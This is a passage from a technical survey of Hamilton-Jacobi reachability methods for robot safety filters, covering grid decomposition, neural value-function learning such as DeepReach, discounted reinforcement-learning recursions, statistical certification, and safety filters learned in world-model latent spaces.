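The robot fails if it hits either wall, so V is the smaller of V₁ and V₂. If it is 5 m from the east wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, and 3 m from the north wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, then V₁ = 1 and V₂ = 2, so V = 1. If it were moving towards the north wall at 4 m/s instead, V₂ would be −1 and the robot could not avoid that wall. The two two-dimensional grids have 5,202 cells in total, compared with 6.8 million for the full four-dimensional problem.

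The result is exact because braking in one direction does not reduce the braking available in the other. In *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) prove this for any system whose parts have separate controls and evolve independently of each other's private state entries, though the parts may share other entries.

When the two parts share a control, the combined result can label an unsafe state safe. Suppose the limit of 2 m/s² now applies to the robot's total braking, as it would if tyre grip were the limit. The robot is 4.5 m from both walls and moving towards each at 4 m/s. Either part on its own can use all the braking and stop in 4 m, so V₁ and V₂ are both +0.5. But the robot has to brake in both directions at once. By symmetry, it does best to divide the braking equally, which leaves 1.41 m/s² for each direction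 and a stopping distance of 5.7 m. The true value is therefore about −1.2, while the combined result is +0.5.

Researchers call such states leaking corners. In *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025) give a condition that must hold wherever leaking corners occur. They use it to find the region that may contain these corners and correct the value function there, without solving the whole problem in full dimension.

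### Obstacles that depend on timing

Unlike with two walls, the robot hits a square pillar in the middle of the floor only if both of its coordinates are within the pillar's range at the same moment. Keeping one coordinate out of range is enough to avoid it, so a shared control causes no problem, but the timing now matters. A robot may be certain to cross the pillar's east-west range after one second and its north-south range after four, without ever touching the pillar. If we compute an unsafe set for each coordinate and take the states that belong to both, we wrongly rule out this robot's starting state, though the error is at least on the cautious side.

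Chen and colleagues keep track of the timing by computing, for each moment, the states from which each part must be within its range at exactly that moment. They find the states common to both parts, then combine these over all moments. On the Dubins car, with a square obstacle and a period of half a second, the result matched the full three-dimensional solution. With 251 points per dimension, computing the set for a single moment took about 30 seconds with the split and about 80 minutes without it.

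Over longer periods, combining the sets computed for each moment can miss unsafe states. Suppose a car is approaching a 2 m deep obstacle at 4 m/s from 3.5 m away, and can brake or accelerate at 2 m/s². It needs 4 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle. But it doesn't have to be inside the obstacle at any particular moment. Full braking keeps it out for the first 1.29 seconds, while full acceleration would carry it through the obstacle and out of the far side after 1.08 seconds. The calculation for a single moment ignores earlier collisions, so this state is in none of the sets.

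Chen and colleagues state that the collected set is complete if none of the sets for single moments is empty. In the example, the sets are empty for all moments after one second, so the condition fails, which warns that the collected set may be incomplete. But meeting the condition is not sufficient, because a very deep second obstacle a kilometre down the road would keep every set non-empty and the calculation would still miss the car at 3.5 m.

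When the same disturbance acts on both parts, the combined unsafe set can be too large. For the pillar, one calculation might use a gust from the west and the other a gust from the east, although the wind cannot blow both ways at once.

The quadrotor is a favourable case because, near hover, its ten-dimensional model separates into two four-dimensional parts, one for each horizontal direction, and a two-dimensional part for height. Each part has its own control. At 51 points per dimension, the three grids need 13.5 million cells in total, which fit easily on an ordinary computer.

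The failure set also has to separate. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a ten-dimensional quadrotor flies among spheres, and computing the true solution on a grid is still infeasible. Whether a point lies inside a sphere depends on all three coordinates together, so the problem cannot be split exactly by direction. Engineers could enclose each sphere in a box, but they would lose the free space in the box's corners.

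### Treating coupled states as disturbances

If the parts do affect each other, one can still separate them by treating the connection as unknown. Mitchell and Tomlin used this idea to study three-dimensional problems through two-dimensional projections, with the missing dimension as a disturbance. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, extended it to a four-dimensional model of an aircraft flying at constant altitude. The state consists of the position (x, y), the heading and the speed, which lies between 6 and 12 m/s.

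A four-dimensional aircraft model can be split into two parts, one with x and the heading and the other with y and the speed. Predicting x requires the speed, which is not in the first part, so the calculation treats the speed there as a disturbance that can take any value from 6 to 12 m/s at every moment. It treats the heading the same way in the second part. The real aircraft's motion is always among the motions that the disturbances allow, so any guarantee that holds against the disturbances also holds for the aircraft. With k points per dimension, the amount of computation falls from the order of k⁴ to k².

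Treating a state variable as a disturbance can make the result very cautious. For example, if the disturbance can take any heading at any moment, the model allows the aircraft to reverse direction instantly. Dividing the variable's range into bands reduces this problem. One calculation might cover speeds from 6 to 9 m/s and another 9 to 12 m/s. But each result then covers only trajectories that stay within one band, so narrower bands are not always better. The 2016 experiments used up to 32 bands per variable, and the best number was hard to predict.

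The same method can split the ten-dimensional quadrotor model into five two-dimensional parts, with only about 13,000 cells in total. One part then contains a horizontal position and velocity, but the tilt that accelerates the drone becomes a disturbance, which leaves that part with no control. This may be acceptable over a short period, but given enough time, a worst-case tilt can push the drone into any wall.

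### Solving at a single state

A grid solver computes V everywhere on the grid, although the robot is in only one state at a time. A generalized *Hopf formula* can give V at one chosen state and time without a grid for linear systems, in which the rate of change of each state entry is a weighted sum of the state entries and the inputs.

The braking car is linear and shows why this is possible. Its margin is d, which has the same slope everywhere. Following that slope backwards in time gives the value at any single state with τ seconds left, d − vτ + ½aτ². A failure set with a curved edge involves many slopes, so computing V at a chosen state requires a search for the slope that determines it. The search has one unknown per state dimension, so ten for a ten-dimensional system. Bansal and colleagues report that the method's developers suggest running the search from several starting points,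 because it can stop at the wrong answer.

This suits a filter that only needs to evaluate the current state, but it does not map the whole safe set. Most robots also have nonlinear dynamics. Weekly and Bayen describe recent methods that replace these with linear dynamics and treat the difference as an additional disturbance. These methods keep the guarantee in many dimensions but are more conservative, especially where the linear model fits badly.

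### A bound on the tracking error

FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking) divides the work between a simple model and a detailed one. A planner chooses a route quickly by treating the drone as, for example, a point that can move in any direction. The real drone will stray from this route because it has to tilt before it can accelerate. A reachability computation before the flight determines how far it can stray.

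This computation is again a game, in which one player controls the planned point and the wind to maximize the distance between the point and the drone, and the other controls the drone to minimize it. The solution gives a maximum distance and a controller that keeps the drone within it. During the flight, the planner only has to widen every obstacle by that distance. Bansal and colleagues show a ten-dimensional quadrotor following a three-dimensional path in this way.

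The game depends on the drone's position relative to the planned point, not on the obstacles, so a newly discovered obstacle requires no new reachability computation. But the bound has to cover the worst route the planner could choose. With a bound of 0.3 m, the planner must always treat a 1 m gap as 0.4 m wide, even on routes the drone would follow to within a few centimetres. The game also has to be solved in advance, so the drone's detailed model must still have few state variables or be separable.

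### Starting from an earlier solution

When a problem has changed only slightly, the old value function may be a better starting point than ℓ. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) study such *warm starts* in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*. They prove that the converged result never exceeds the true value function, whatever the starting point, and that it is exact if the starting function is nowhere below the true one.

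Any change for the worse meets this condition. Suppose wet leaves reduce the car's braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s². At 5 m and 4 m/s, the old value is +1 and the new value is −0.33, so the solver only has to lower the value. The same applies to a heavier load, stronger wind or a larger failure set.

If the leaves dry out, the solver starts with values of V that are too low, and they may stay too low. The same is true if it starts from the constant −100 m. Herbert and colleagues found that most low starting points still led to the right answer, but the solver must allow V to rise as far as ℓ. Many solvers always keep the smaller of the old and new values, so they can never correct a starting point that is too low.

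The savings from a warm start are modest. For the ten-dimensional quadrotor, already split into three parts, a warm start reduced the computation time from 3.7 hours to 2.8 after the drone became 5% heavier and the horizontal wind bound rose by 50%. When the drone became lighter and the wind weaker, the times were almost equal. On a two-dimensional problem whose failure set had shrunk, the warm start was slower, taking 9.3 seconds instead of 6.0. A warm start can reduce the number of updates, but it doesn't change the number of grid cells.

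### When to use a grid

A grid is the right choice if formulas describe both the dynamics and the failure set, and the state has at most four entries. The state can be larger if it splits into parts of that size, the failure set splits too, and recombining the parts never labels an unsafe state as safe.

The grid spacing should depend on the precision the task requires. The computed boundary may be wrong by about one cell, so a robot that has to pass within 10 cm of a shelf needs cells smaller than 10 cm. The number of cells is the number of points per dimension raised to the power of the state dimension. Each cell takes 4 bytes, and several copies of the grid have to fit in memory because the solver needs working space.

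When the state has three entries, a robot can recompute the set while it moves, using about 50 points per dimension. With four, it is limited to about 30 points per dimension or a few updates per second. With five, the set usually has to be computed in advance. With more than five, if none of the other methods fits the system, the remaining option is to approximate V with a neural network. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) does this on test problems with up to 80 dimensions.

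## Learning the value function when the state is known

A neural network that replaces the grid takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V, so the computer stores only the network's weights. The networks in DeepReach, the best-known method of this kind, have fewer than a million weights and fit in 4 MB.

The network cannot be trained on known values of V because the grid cannot supply them. One method instead trains the network to satisfy the differential equation for V. Another simulates single steps of the robot's motion and applies the recursion for V to them. Both methods need the full state and a way to predict the next one.

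### Training on the differential equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, use the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality as the training signal. Each training round draws about 65,000 random states. At each one, the program computes the network's value and its slopes, then measures how badly they violate the equation:

loss = |V(s, T) − ℓ(s)| + λ · |min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(s) − V(s, t) }|

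The first term applies only to samples at the final time T, and the number λ sets the weight of the second.

Suppose the network for the braking car has so far learned only the margin, and V = d at all times. At 3 m and 4 m/s, ∂V/∂t is 0, H is −4 and ℓ − V is 0. The minimum is −4, so the second term contributes 4λ to the loss, and training changes the weights to reduce it. This term is zero everywhere for the true value function, but it is also zero everywhere for the constant function V = −100 m, so the loss also needs the first term.

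The loss contains the slopes of the value function, so the network must represent them well. Most networks use ReLU units, which build a function out of flat pieces whose slopes jump from one piece to the next. Bansal and Tomlin use sine functions instead. On a three-dimensional pursuit game with a known solution, their network put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. Networks with other common units had mean squared errors about ten times as large.

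They then described the same game by the full positions and headings of both vehicles, which doubles the state dimension to six. The error hardly changed, and training took 17 hours instead of 16. Training time depends on how complicated V is, and V was no more complicated than before. The method also handled a nine-dimensional game in which two vehicles evade a third. The network found states in which the pursuer can force the two evaders into each other, which checking the vehicles in pairs would miss. No grid solution exists for comparison in nine dimensions, so the evidence is a few simulated trajectories that ended as the network predicted. Bansal and Tomlin suspect that the value functions of many common robots have a simpler structure than the state dimension suggests, but they do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general.

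The loss also requires H, the best rate at which the robot can raise V. If the state's rate of change is linear in each input, the best value of each input is at one of its limits and a formula gives H, as for the Dubins car. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that have no such formula, such as a vehicle that slows down when it turns sharply. The method searches for the best control and the worst disturbance at every sampled state. Li, Verma and colleagues prove that training can treat the resulting inputs as constants, because shifting them slightly away from the optimum has no first-order effect on H. Each round of training therefore takes much less computation. In a 50-dimensional pursuit game, 96% of the sampled states that the network labelled safe stayed safe in simulation, compared with 99% in ten dimensions. The simulated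 pursuers used the learned strategy, though, so better pursuers might have succeeded more often.

### Building in the final condition

The order of training matters because V at any time depends on V at later times. If the network trained on the whole period from the start of training, it could satisfy the equation at early times with values unrelated to ℓ. DeepReach therefore first trains only at time T, for 10,000 rounds in the three-dimensional game. Over the next 100,000 rounds, it gradually extends the sampled period backwards, as a grid solver steps back from T.

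Even then the network matches ℓ only approximately at time T, and the error spreads to earlier times. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, remove it by writing the value function as

V(s, t) = ℓ(s) + (T − t) · N(s, t)

where N is the network's output. At t = T the second term vanishes whatever the network returns, so the loss needs only the equation and there is no λ to choose. For the braking car at 4 m/s, N should be −4 just before the end and −2 when two seconds remain. From 3 m this gives 3 + 2 × (−2) = −1, the correct value.

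Singh and colleagues compared the two versions by how much of the state space a statistical check could certify at a 99.99% safety level. The share rose from 41% to 61% for a robot steering among five obstacles, and from 0.4% to 33% for a rocket that had to reach a small landing zone. Adding ℓ to the network's output without the factor T − t gave only 12% on the rocket, so most of the gain came from making the condition exact.

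### What a small loss guarantees

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that, under three conditions, if the DeepReach loss goes to zero, the largest error between the network and the true value function on any bounded region also goes to zero.

The true V must have a gradient everywhere. The braking car meets this condition, but the Dubins car does not, because its V has a kink. The loss must also be the largest violation of the equation over all states and times, whereas DeepReach minimizes an average over samples, which can be tiny even when the network is badly wrong in a thin region. Finally, the loss must go to zero, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will achieve this.

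The choice of loss matters in practice. Hofgard took a DeepReach network after 16 hours of ordinary training and trained it for another five minutes on the largest sampled violation. The largest error fell noticeably, and the unsafe set improved for vehicles heading straight at each other, where it had been worst.

Training can also converge to a wrong solution. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the original DeepReach on a model of a drone that moves only vertically. The network labelled nearly the whole state space safe, but 81% of the states it labelled safe led to failure.

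Random sampling contributes to such errors because few random states lie near the boundary of the unsafe set. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) generate trajectories that touch the edge of the failure set without crossing it, and add their states to the training data. For the braking car, such a trajectory reaches the wall at zero speed, and running full braking backwards in time from there traces out the boundary of the unsafe set. The method uses conditions from optimal control theory to trace the boundary for systems without a simple formula. Dallas and colleagues applied it to a racing car with eight state entries and report faster training and fewer failures than with uniform sampling.

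### Reinforcement learning and the discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and improves its estimates from the results. This suits robots whose simulator is a black box, because the program needs only the next state, not a formula for the dynamics. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but safety depends on the lowest margin, so the program uses the recursion from the grid calculation. For each simulated step, it computes min{ℓ, max V(next)} with its current network and trains the network towards the result.

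The network therefore supplies part of its own training target. Training this way is reliable if each update is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate value functions by a fixed factor. The undiscounted recursion is not a contraction, because it leaves constant value functions below every margin unchanged, so the constants −50 and −100, for example, stay 50 apart.

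The usual remedy, which Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a *discount factor* γ slightly below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ ℓ(s), max over actions u of V(next state) }

This update is a contraction. If two candidates differ by at most D at every state, their highest values over the next states also differ by at most D, because the values at each next state do. Taking the minimum with the same ℓ cannot widen the gap. Multiplying by γ reduces it to at most γD, and adding the same (1 − γ)ℓ to both leaves it unchanged. At a state with a margin of 3 m and γ = 0.9, candidates that equal −50 and −100 everywhere are updated to −44.7 and −89.7, so their difference falls from 50 to 45. After k updates, the difference is at most γᵏD. The recursion therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. The argument also holds with a worst-case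 disturbance.

### How discounting hides distant failures

The solution of the discounted recursion is not the true V. Suppose the margin is +1 at every step until an unavoidable failure, where it is −1. The true value is −1 all along. One step before the failure, the discounted value is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Each earlier step multiplies the previous value by γ and adds 1 − γ, so the value k steps before the failure is

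V = 1 − 2γᵏ

With γ = 0.9, this is −0.06 six steps before the failure and +0.04 seven steps before it, so all states seven or more steps from certain failure look safe. With γ = 0.99, all states 69 or more steps from certain failure look safe.

The braking car's margin shrinks gradually, so a warning comes earlier, but the boundary still moves. With positions computed every 0.1 s, the discounted value is a weighted average of the margins the car will have under full braking. At 4 m/s, the true boundary is 4 m from the wall.

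| γ | Certain failure looks safe from | The same at 0.1 s per step | Braking car's boundary at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps before | 0.7 s | 2.10 m |
| 0.99 | 69 steps before | 6.9 s | 3.73 m |
| 0.999 | 693 steps before | 69.3 s | 3.97 m |

At γ = 0.9, the car at 3 m and 4 m/s gets a value of +0.9, although it will hit the wall within a second.

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe but never the reverse, because the present margin is never below V and mixing it in can only raise the estimate. The effect also depends on the length of the time step. Making the step ten times shorter while leaving γ at 0.99 reduces the 6.9 seconds to 0.69.

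A γ very close to 1 would avoid most of this, but it slows learning. The number of updates needed to guarantee that an initial error halves is again 7, 69 or 693, because in both cases γᵏ must fall to one half. Network errors also matter more. Lee and colleagues cite a standard bound on their effect that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so it increases a hundredfold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

Many programs therefore raise γ towards 1 in stages during training, starting from a low value at which the estimates settle quickly. Each stage starts from the previous solution, which is already close to the new one. The estimated unsafe set grows as γ rises. In the car example, its boundary moves from 2.10 m to 3.73 m and then 3.97 m. If training stops early, the set is too small. Even a completed schedule ends with γ below 1, so the set still omits states that lead to failure far enough in the future.

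### Operators that preserve the true set

Two methods from 2026 keep the contraction without this bias. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount only the future. Written for avoiding failure, their recursion is essentially

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ · max over actions u of V(next state) }

Here a margin k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, which is positive and so preserves the margin's sign. In the unavoidable-failure example, the value k steps before the failure is −γᵏ, which is negative for every k. The proof of contraction is almost the same as before.

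The size of V now carries less information. Over an unlimited period, every safe state has a value of exactly 0, because discounting shrinks even a large margin to nothing if it lies far enough ahead. Unsafe states have values below 0, but only slightly below if failure is far off. With γ = 0.9, a failure 44 steps away gives a value of about −0.01, and a network with errors of that size cannot reliably tell such a state from a safe one. The exact solution has the right sign, but a learned one may miss distant failures. El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on a system much like the braking car and on the Dubins car, where the learned boundary aligned well with a grid solution. They leave open whether training with a network always converges.

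Lee and colleagues obtain a contraction with no discount factor at all. They divide the period into time slices and work backwards from T, with a separate set of network weights for each slice. Within a slice, they estimate ∂V/∂t from the next slice, a time Δ later, and H from a short simulated motion of length δ. Putting both estimates into the equation and solving for V gives

V(s, t) = min{ ℓ(s), (1 − β) · V(s, t + Δ) + β · max over u of V(next state, t) }

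with β = Δ/(Δ + δ). The later slice is already fixed, so only the term with β contains unknown values. Since β is below 1, each update shrinks differences by that factor. If Δ and δ are equal, it halves them. The constant −100 is no longer a solution, because the fixed slice contradicts it. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this scheme approaches the true V as Δ and δ shrink.

On the vertical drone, 0.06% of the states that this method labelled safe led to failure, compared with 1.4% for a version of DeepReach that also learns from a planner's simulated trajectories. On a 40-dimensional problem, this method did worse, at 3.0% compared with 0.25% for the DeepReach version. The theory and the tests include a control but no disturbance.

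### Learning the worst disturbance

A worst-case disturbance makes learning harder. If the disturbance is a wind of any strength and direction, the program cannot try every possible wind at each step. ISAACS (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) trains one network to choose disturbances that lower V and, at the same time, another to choose robot controls that raise it.

The accuracy of the resulting V depends on how well the disturbance network has learned, and V is too high if the network never finds the most harmful gust. Feng and colleagues add that the control, the disturbance and the value estimate all change at once during such training, so each has to learn while the others are changing, and errors can build up over long periods.

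The paper's own method avoids the contest. It applies to systems whose dynamics are linear in the control and the disturbance, where the best choice for each input is nearly always one of its limits. For the braking car, the program simulates one step of full braking and one of full acceleration, then compares V at the two resulting states. It tests each input separately, so 79 inputs require 158 evaluations instead of one for each of the 2⁷⁹ combinations. The control and disturbance networks then learn to copy the better choice for each input. The program never computes the slopes of V, which is why the paper's title includes "gradient-free".

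The program trains the value network backwards from T, one time window at a time. Before moving to an earlier window, it simulates the learned policies and corrects the network where its values differ from the simulated outcomes, with an extra penalty for predicting safety where the simulated trajectory was unsafe. It then freezes the network for that window and uses it as the final condition for the earlier one.

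### Results from 10 to 16,000 inputs

Feng and colleagues compared the method with a planner-assisted DeepReach and with reinforcement learning. In a ten-dimensional test, two cars had eight seconds to pass a stranded vehicle from opposite directions. From ordinary starting positions, the new method failed in 286 of 100,000 simulations, while the other two methods succeeded in fewer than 4%.

In another test, a 13-dimensional quadrotor had to fly through a gate within strict speed limits. The new policy succeeded from only 4.8% of random states, but no policy could have succeeded from many of the others because gravity would soon pull the drone past its vertical speed limit. The DeepReach version succeeded from 0.6% and ISAACS from none, although ISAACS had labelled 68% of the state space safe. Feng and colleagues tuned the rival methods themselves, so specialists in those methods might have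 gotten better results from them.

The 80-dimensional problem consists of one system that nobody controls and 79 controlled ones that respond to it. Because it separates into small parts, a true solution is available for comparison. The network labelled as promising 2.1% of the states from which success was impossible. DeepReach with planner data did equally well, and reinforcement learning mislabelled about a quarter of them. The test shows that a network can handle 80 inputs, but the problem is easier than controlling a robot whose 80 state entries all affect one another. The new method also had no clear advantage on this problem.

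The racing test has far more inputs, over 16,000 numbers. The network receives an overhead map of 128 by 128 pixels, each marked as free or blocked, along with the car's speed, rotation, slip and steering angle. It trained for about an hour on 20 simulated tracks. A filter based on its values was then applied to a deliberately poor driving program at about 9 m/s. In 50 trials of 40 seconds each, the filtered car never crashed on familiar or new tracks. Without the filter, about half the trials ended in a collision. Fifty trials without a crash are consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

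A small physical car with the filter also completed ten laps of a new track without a collision, averaging 1.07 m/s. The unfiltered program crashed three times on its first lap. A computer, not a camera on the car, produced the images in these tests. It drew them from a map of the track and the car's position, which a motion-capture system measured in the physical test. The images therefore showed nearby track boundaries even where a corner would have hidden them from the car's own sensors.

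### Checking a learned set by simulation

None of these methods guarantees that a particular trained network is right, but engineers can test the network after training if they have a reliable simulator. Singh et al. and Feng et al. both use a check by Lin and Bansal. A state is safe if the learned safety policy keeps the robot safe from there, so the check does not need the true V.

In one form of the check, called *scenario optimization*, the engineer picks a threshold δ and considers only states with a learned value above it. The engineer samples random states from this region and simulates the safety policy from each. If the policy fails in any simulation, the engineer raises δ, which enlarges the unsafe set, and repeats with new samples.

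If more than a fraction ε of the region led to failure, the chance that all N simulations succeed would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 1%, about 2,300 successes bring that chance below one in ten billion, the level Feng and colleagues use. For ε = 0.01%, it takes about 230,000. This bound does not depend on the state dimension, so the test needs no more simulations for a state with 80 entries than for one with three.

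Another form uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for bounding errors on new examples from errors on test examples. For each simulated state, the program compares the learned value with the lowest margin the robot reached. It then finds a correction large enough to cover all but a chosen small fraction of the errors and subtracts it from V everywhere.

A few large errors can therefore greatly reduce the certified space. For the robot among five obstacles, the two versions of DeepReach found 92% and 95% of the true unsafe set, but the less accurate one made larger errors in the narrow gaps between obstacles. Correcting for these errors everywhere left 41% of the state space certified, compared with 61% for the other version.

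The certificate bounds the failure rate among states sampled the same way as the test states, usually evenly across the region, but a robot visits some states more often than others. If it mostly reaches into one tight corner, the 1% of states that fail may be the ones it visits most.

Lee and colleagues found errors that such sampling misses. On their 40-dimensional problem, the DeepReach version with planner data had the best overall accuracy. They compared its boundary with the true one on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. On 72 of them it had the wrong number of boundary curves, and on nine it had no boundary. The slices occupy a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so random samples almost never land near them.

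The certificate also covers only the simulated period, dynamics and disturbances.

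## Building a safety filter in a world model's latent space

The earlier learned methods need the robot's state, a formula or simulator for its dynamics, and a formula for its failure set. Engineers have none of these for an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues learn all three from recordings of the robot. A world model provides the state and the dynamics, a classifier serves as the margin function, and reinforcement learning solves the same recursion.

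They built such filters for three systems: the Dubins car from the grid example, now observed through images and its heading; a simulated robot arm that has to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them; and a real arm that handles an open bag of Skittles.

### Recording the robot, including its failures

The work starts with recordings of the robot's actions and observations, which consist of camera images and the robot's own measurements, such as joint angles. For the car, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 2,000 trajectories of random steering, each up to 100 steps long. For the bag, they recorded 1,000 trajectories of random arm movements, 150 demonstrations in which the bag stayed full, and 150 in which sweets ended up on the table.

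Random movements show the effects of many actions, including ones no competent operator would choose. But an arm moving at random will seldom grasp a bag and lift it, so demonstrations have to cover that part of the task.

The recordings must also include spills, because the filter can prevent only failures that its world model can predict. If no bag in the recordings spills, the model has no basis for predicting that a hard pull will empty one. Without pictures of spilled sweets, the classifier cannot learn to recognize a spill either. In both cases, V will tend to be positive even where a spill is certain.

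Training data that lacks some actions makes the filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the car's world model on recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter labelled states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. Missing examples of failure are more dangerous because they make the filter label unsafe states as safe.

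Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, add that the data should include rare outcomes and varied physical conditions. Their robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the same movement can serve the egg or flip it over, depending on how slippery the spatula is. They recorded 900 trajectories for this task by controlling the robot remotely.

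Spilling sweets on purpose does little harm, but for a robot that carries hot oil or works next to people, engineers would have to stage or simulate the failures, and the recordings might then differ from real failures. The recordings don't need to show anyone saving a bag that is about to spill, because the recursion finds the best action by comparing predicted outcomes.

### Choosing a world model

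The method works with different kinds of world model, and Nakamura and colleagues used two. Each has an encoder, which produces the latent state z, and a transition model, which predicts the next latent state for a given action.

The world model for the car and the blocks is a *recurrent state-space model*. Its latent state consists of a memory, which the model updates from the previous latent state and action, and a random part, which it draws from a probability distribution. During training, another network learns to reconstruct the camera image from the latent state. The model also predicts the distribution of the random part before it receives the new image, and training brings this prediction closer to the distribution computed with the image.

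The world model for the bag was DINO-WM, which is based on DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had already trained. DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. Its weights stay fixed, and only the transition model learns from the robot's recordings. It learns to predict the next set of patch descriptions from the last three frames and actions.

Both latent states are high-dimensional. The car's true state has three entries, but its latent state has 544, with 512 for the memory and 32 for the random part. A grid with only two points per entry would need about 10¹⁶⁴ cells. For the bag, the latent state has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers per camera view, twice as many as a 128 by 128 colour picture. The latent space provides dynamics and a definition of failure that nobody could write down, but it is still too large for a grid. As with the larger state-based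 problems, the only practical option is to approximate V with a neural network. In a follow-up study with the same bag, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) first averages the descriptions over all patches, which leaves the value network with 786 inputs.

The recurrent model has the advantage of a compact, task-specific latent state. It predicts distributions, so it can represent an action that sometimes goes wrong, and engineers can inspect its predictions as reconstructed images. But it has to learn to interpret images using only the robot's own recordings.

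DINO-WM starts with pretrained DINOv2 features, which represent similar objects in similar ways. Nakamura and colleagues show that candy bags of different colours have similar features, which could help a filter trained on a red bag work on a green one. But the features do not capture how a bag moves, so the transition model has to learn that from only the 1,300 recordings. DINO-WM also returns a single prediction without an estimate of its uncertainty.

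The two approaches can be combined. For the fried egg, Seo and Bajcsy trained a probabilistic recurrent model on fixed features from DINOv3, a newer version of the image network.

### From labelled images to a margin function

The margin function needs examples of failed and safe observations. In simulation, the simulator supplied the labels. A red block counted as fallen once it leaned within one radian (57°) of the table. For the real bag, the lead author labelled the images by hand. Sweets stay spilled once they fall out, so marking one frame per trajectory was enough. Everything before that frame counted as safe and everything after it as failed. Labelling all 1,300 trajectories took about two and a half hours, or seven seconds each. A failure that can end, such as a gripper touching a forbidden object and then withdrawing, would need a mark at every change between safe and failed.

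The labeller marks only whether a failure is visible. They do not have to judge how close the bag is to spilling or whether a spill has become inevitable, because V will represent that. According to Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, some earlier latent-space methods required labels for a set of states in which the robot can remain safe forever, which is much harder to identify.

Software could take over the labelling. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* includes a prompt for a model to judge only whether the robot has violated a written constraint, based on a short, ordered sequence of images. A sequence can reveal movement or contact that a single image may not.

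The classifier is a small network that takes a latent state and returns a number ℓ(z). Its training loss is

loss = average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failed images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}

This is a *hinge loss*. A safe image adds nothing once its margin is at least δ, and a failed image adds nothing once its margin is at most −δ. With δ = 0.75, the value in the follow-up study, a safe image with a margin of 0.9 adds nothing, one with 0.5 adds 0.25, and one that the network wrongly places at −0.2 adds 0.95. The loss is averaged separately over safe and failed images, so a few failed images have as much total weight as many safe ones.

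If δ were zero, the network could reach a loss of zero by returning 0 for every image, without telling safe from failed. With δ = 0.75, returning 0 everywhere gives an average loss of 0.75 in each group. The classifier also needs failed images. Without them, the second average in the formula disappears, and a network that returns +0.75 for every image has a loss of zero and an empty failure set.

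The loss does not limit how large the margins can become, so two equally harmless scenes might get margins of 1 and 20. Nakamura and colleagues therefore pass the output through tanh, which compresses it to between −1 and 1. The two scenes then get 0.76 and 1.00. The margin also has to be bounded to guarantee that the discounted recursion has exactly one solution.

### Training the classifier with the world model or afterwards

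Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier together with the world model for the car and the blocks, but after the world model for the bag. Joint training lets the labels influence the encoder, which might otherwise discard details that matter for safety. Training the classifier afterwards requires labels for only part of the data. It also lets engineers change the definition of failure without retraining the world model, although they still have to relearn V.

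In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) found little benefit from training the safety classifier jointly with the world model. In their simulation, a ball rolls through a maze and must avoid a block that appears only in the camera images. They tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. When the classifier was trained after the world model, the filter did not tell the scenes apart in any pair. With joint training, it got both scenes right in 10% of pairs. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, it got both right in 86%.

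The comparison covers one environment and one training run for each of the two world models. The joint training also gave the safety labels a fixed weight, and a heavier weight might have preserved more information about the block. Still, the result shows that training with safety labels does not ensure that the latent state retains the information the labels depend on.

### A margin without a scale

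The signed distance to an obstacle falls steadily as a robot approaches, but a classifier's output may barely change until the failure is visible. Suppose a classifier for the braking car returns about 0.9 for every picture without a crash and about −0.9 for every picture with one. V is then close to 0.9 wherever the car can still stop and close to −0.9 everywhere else. V has the right sign, but it barely drops as the car nears the boundary, so it gives almost no warning.

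Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a link between the two functions. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states under the same action. If γL is below 1, the steepest slope of V is at most the steepest slope of ℓ times

max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) }

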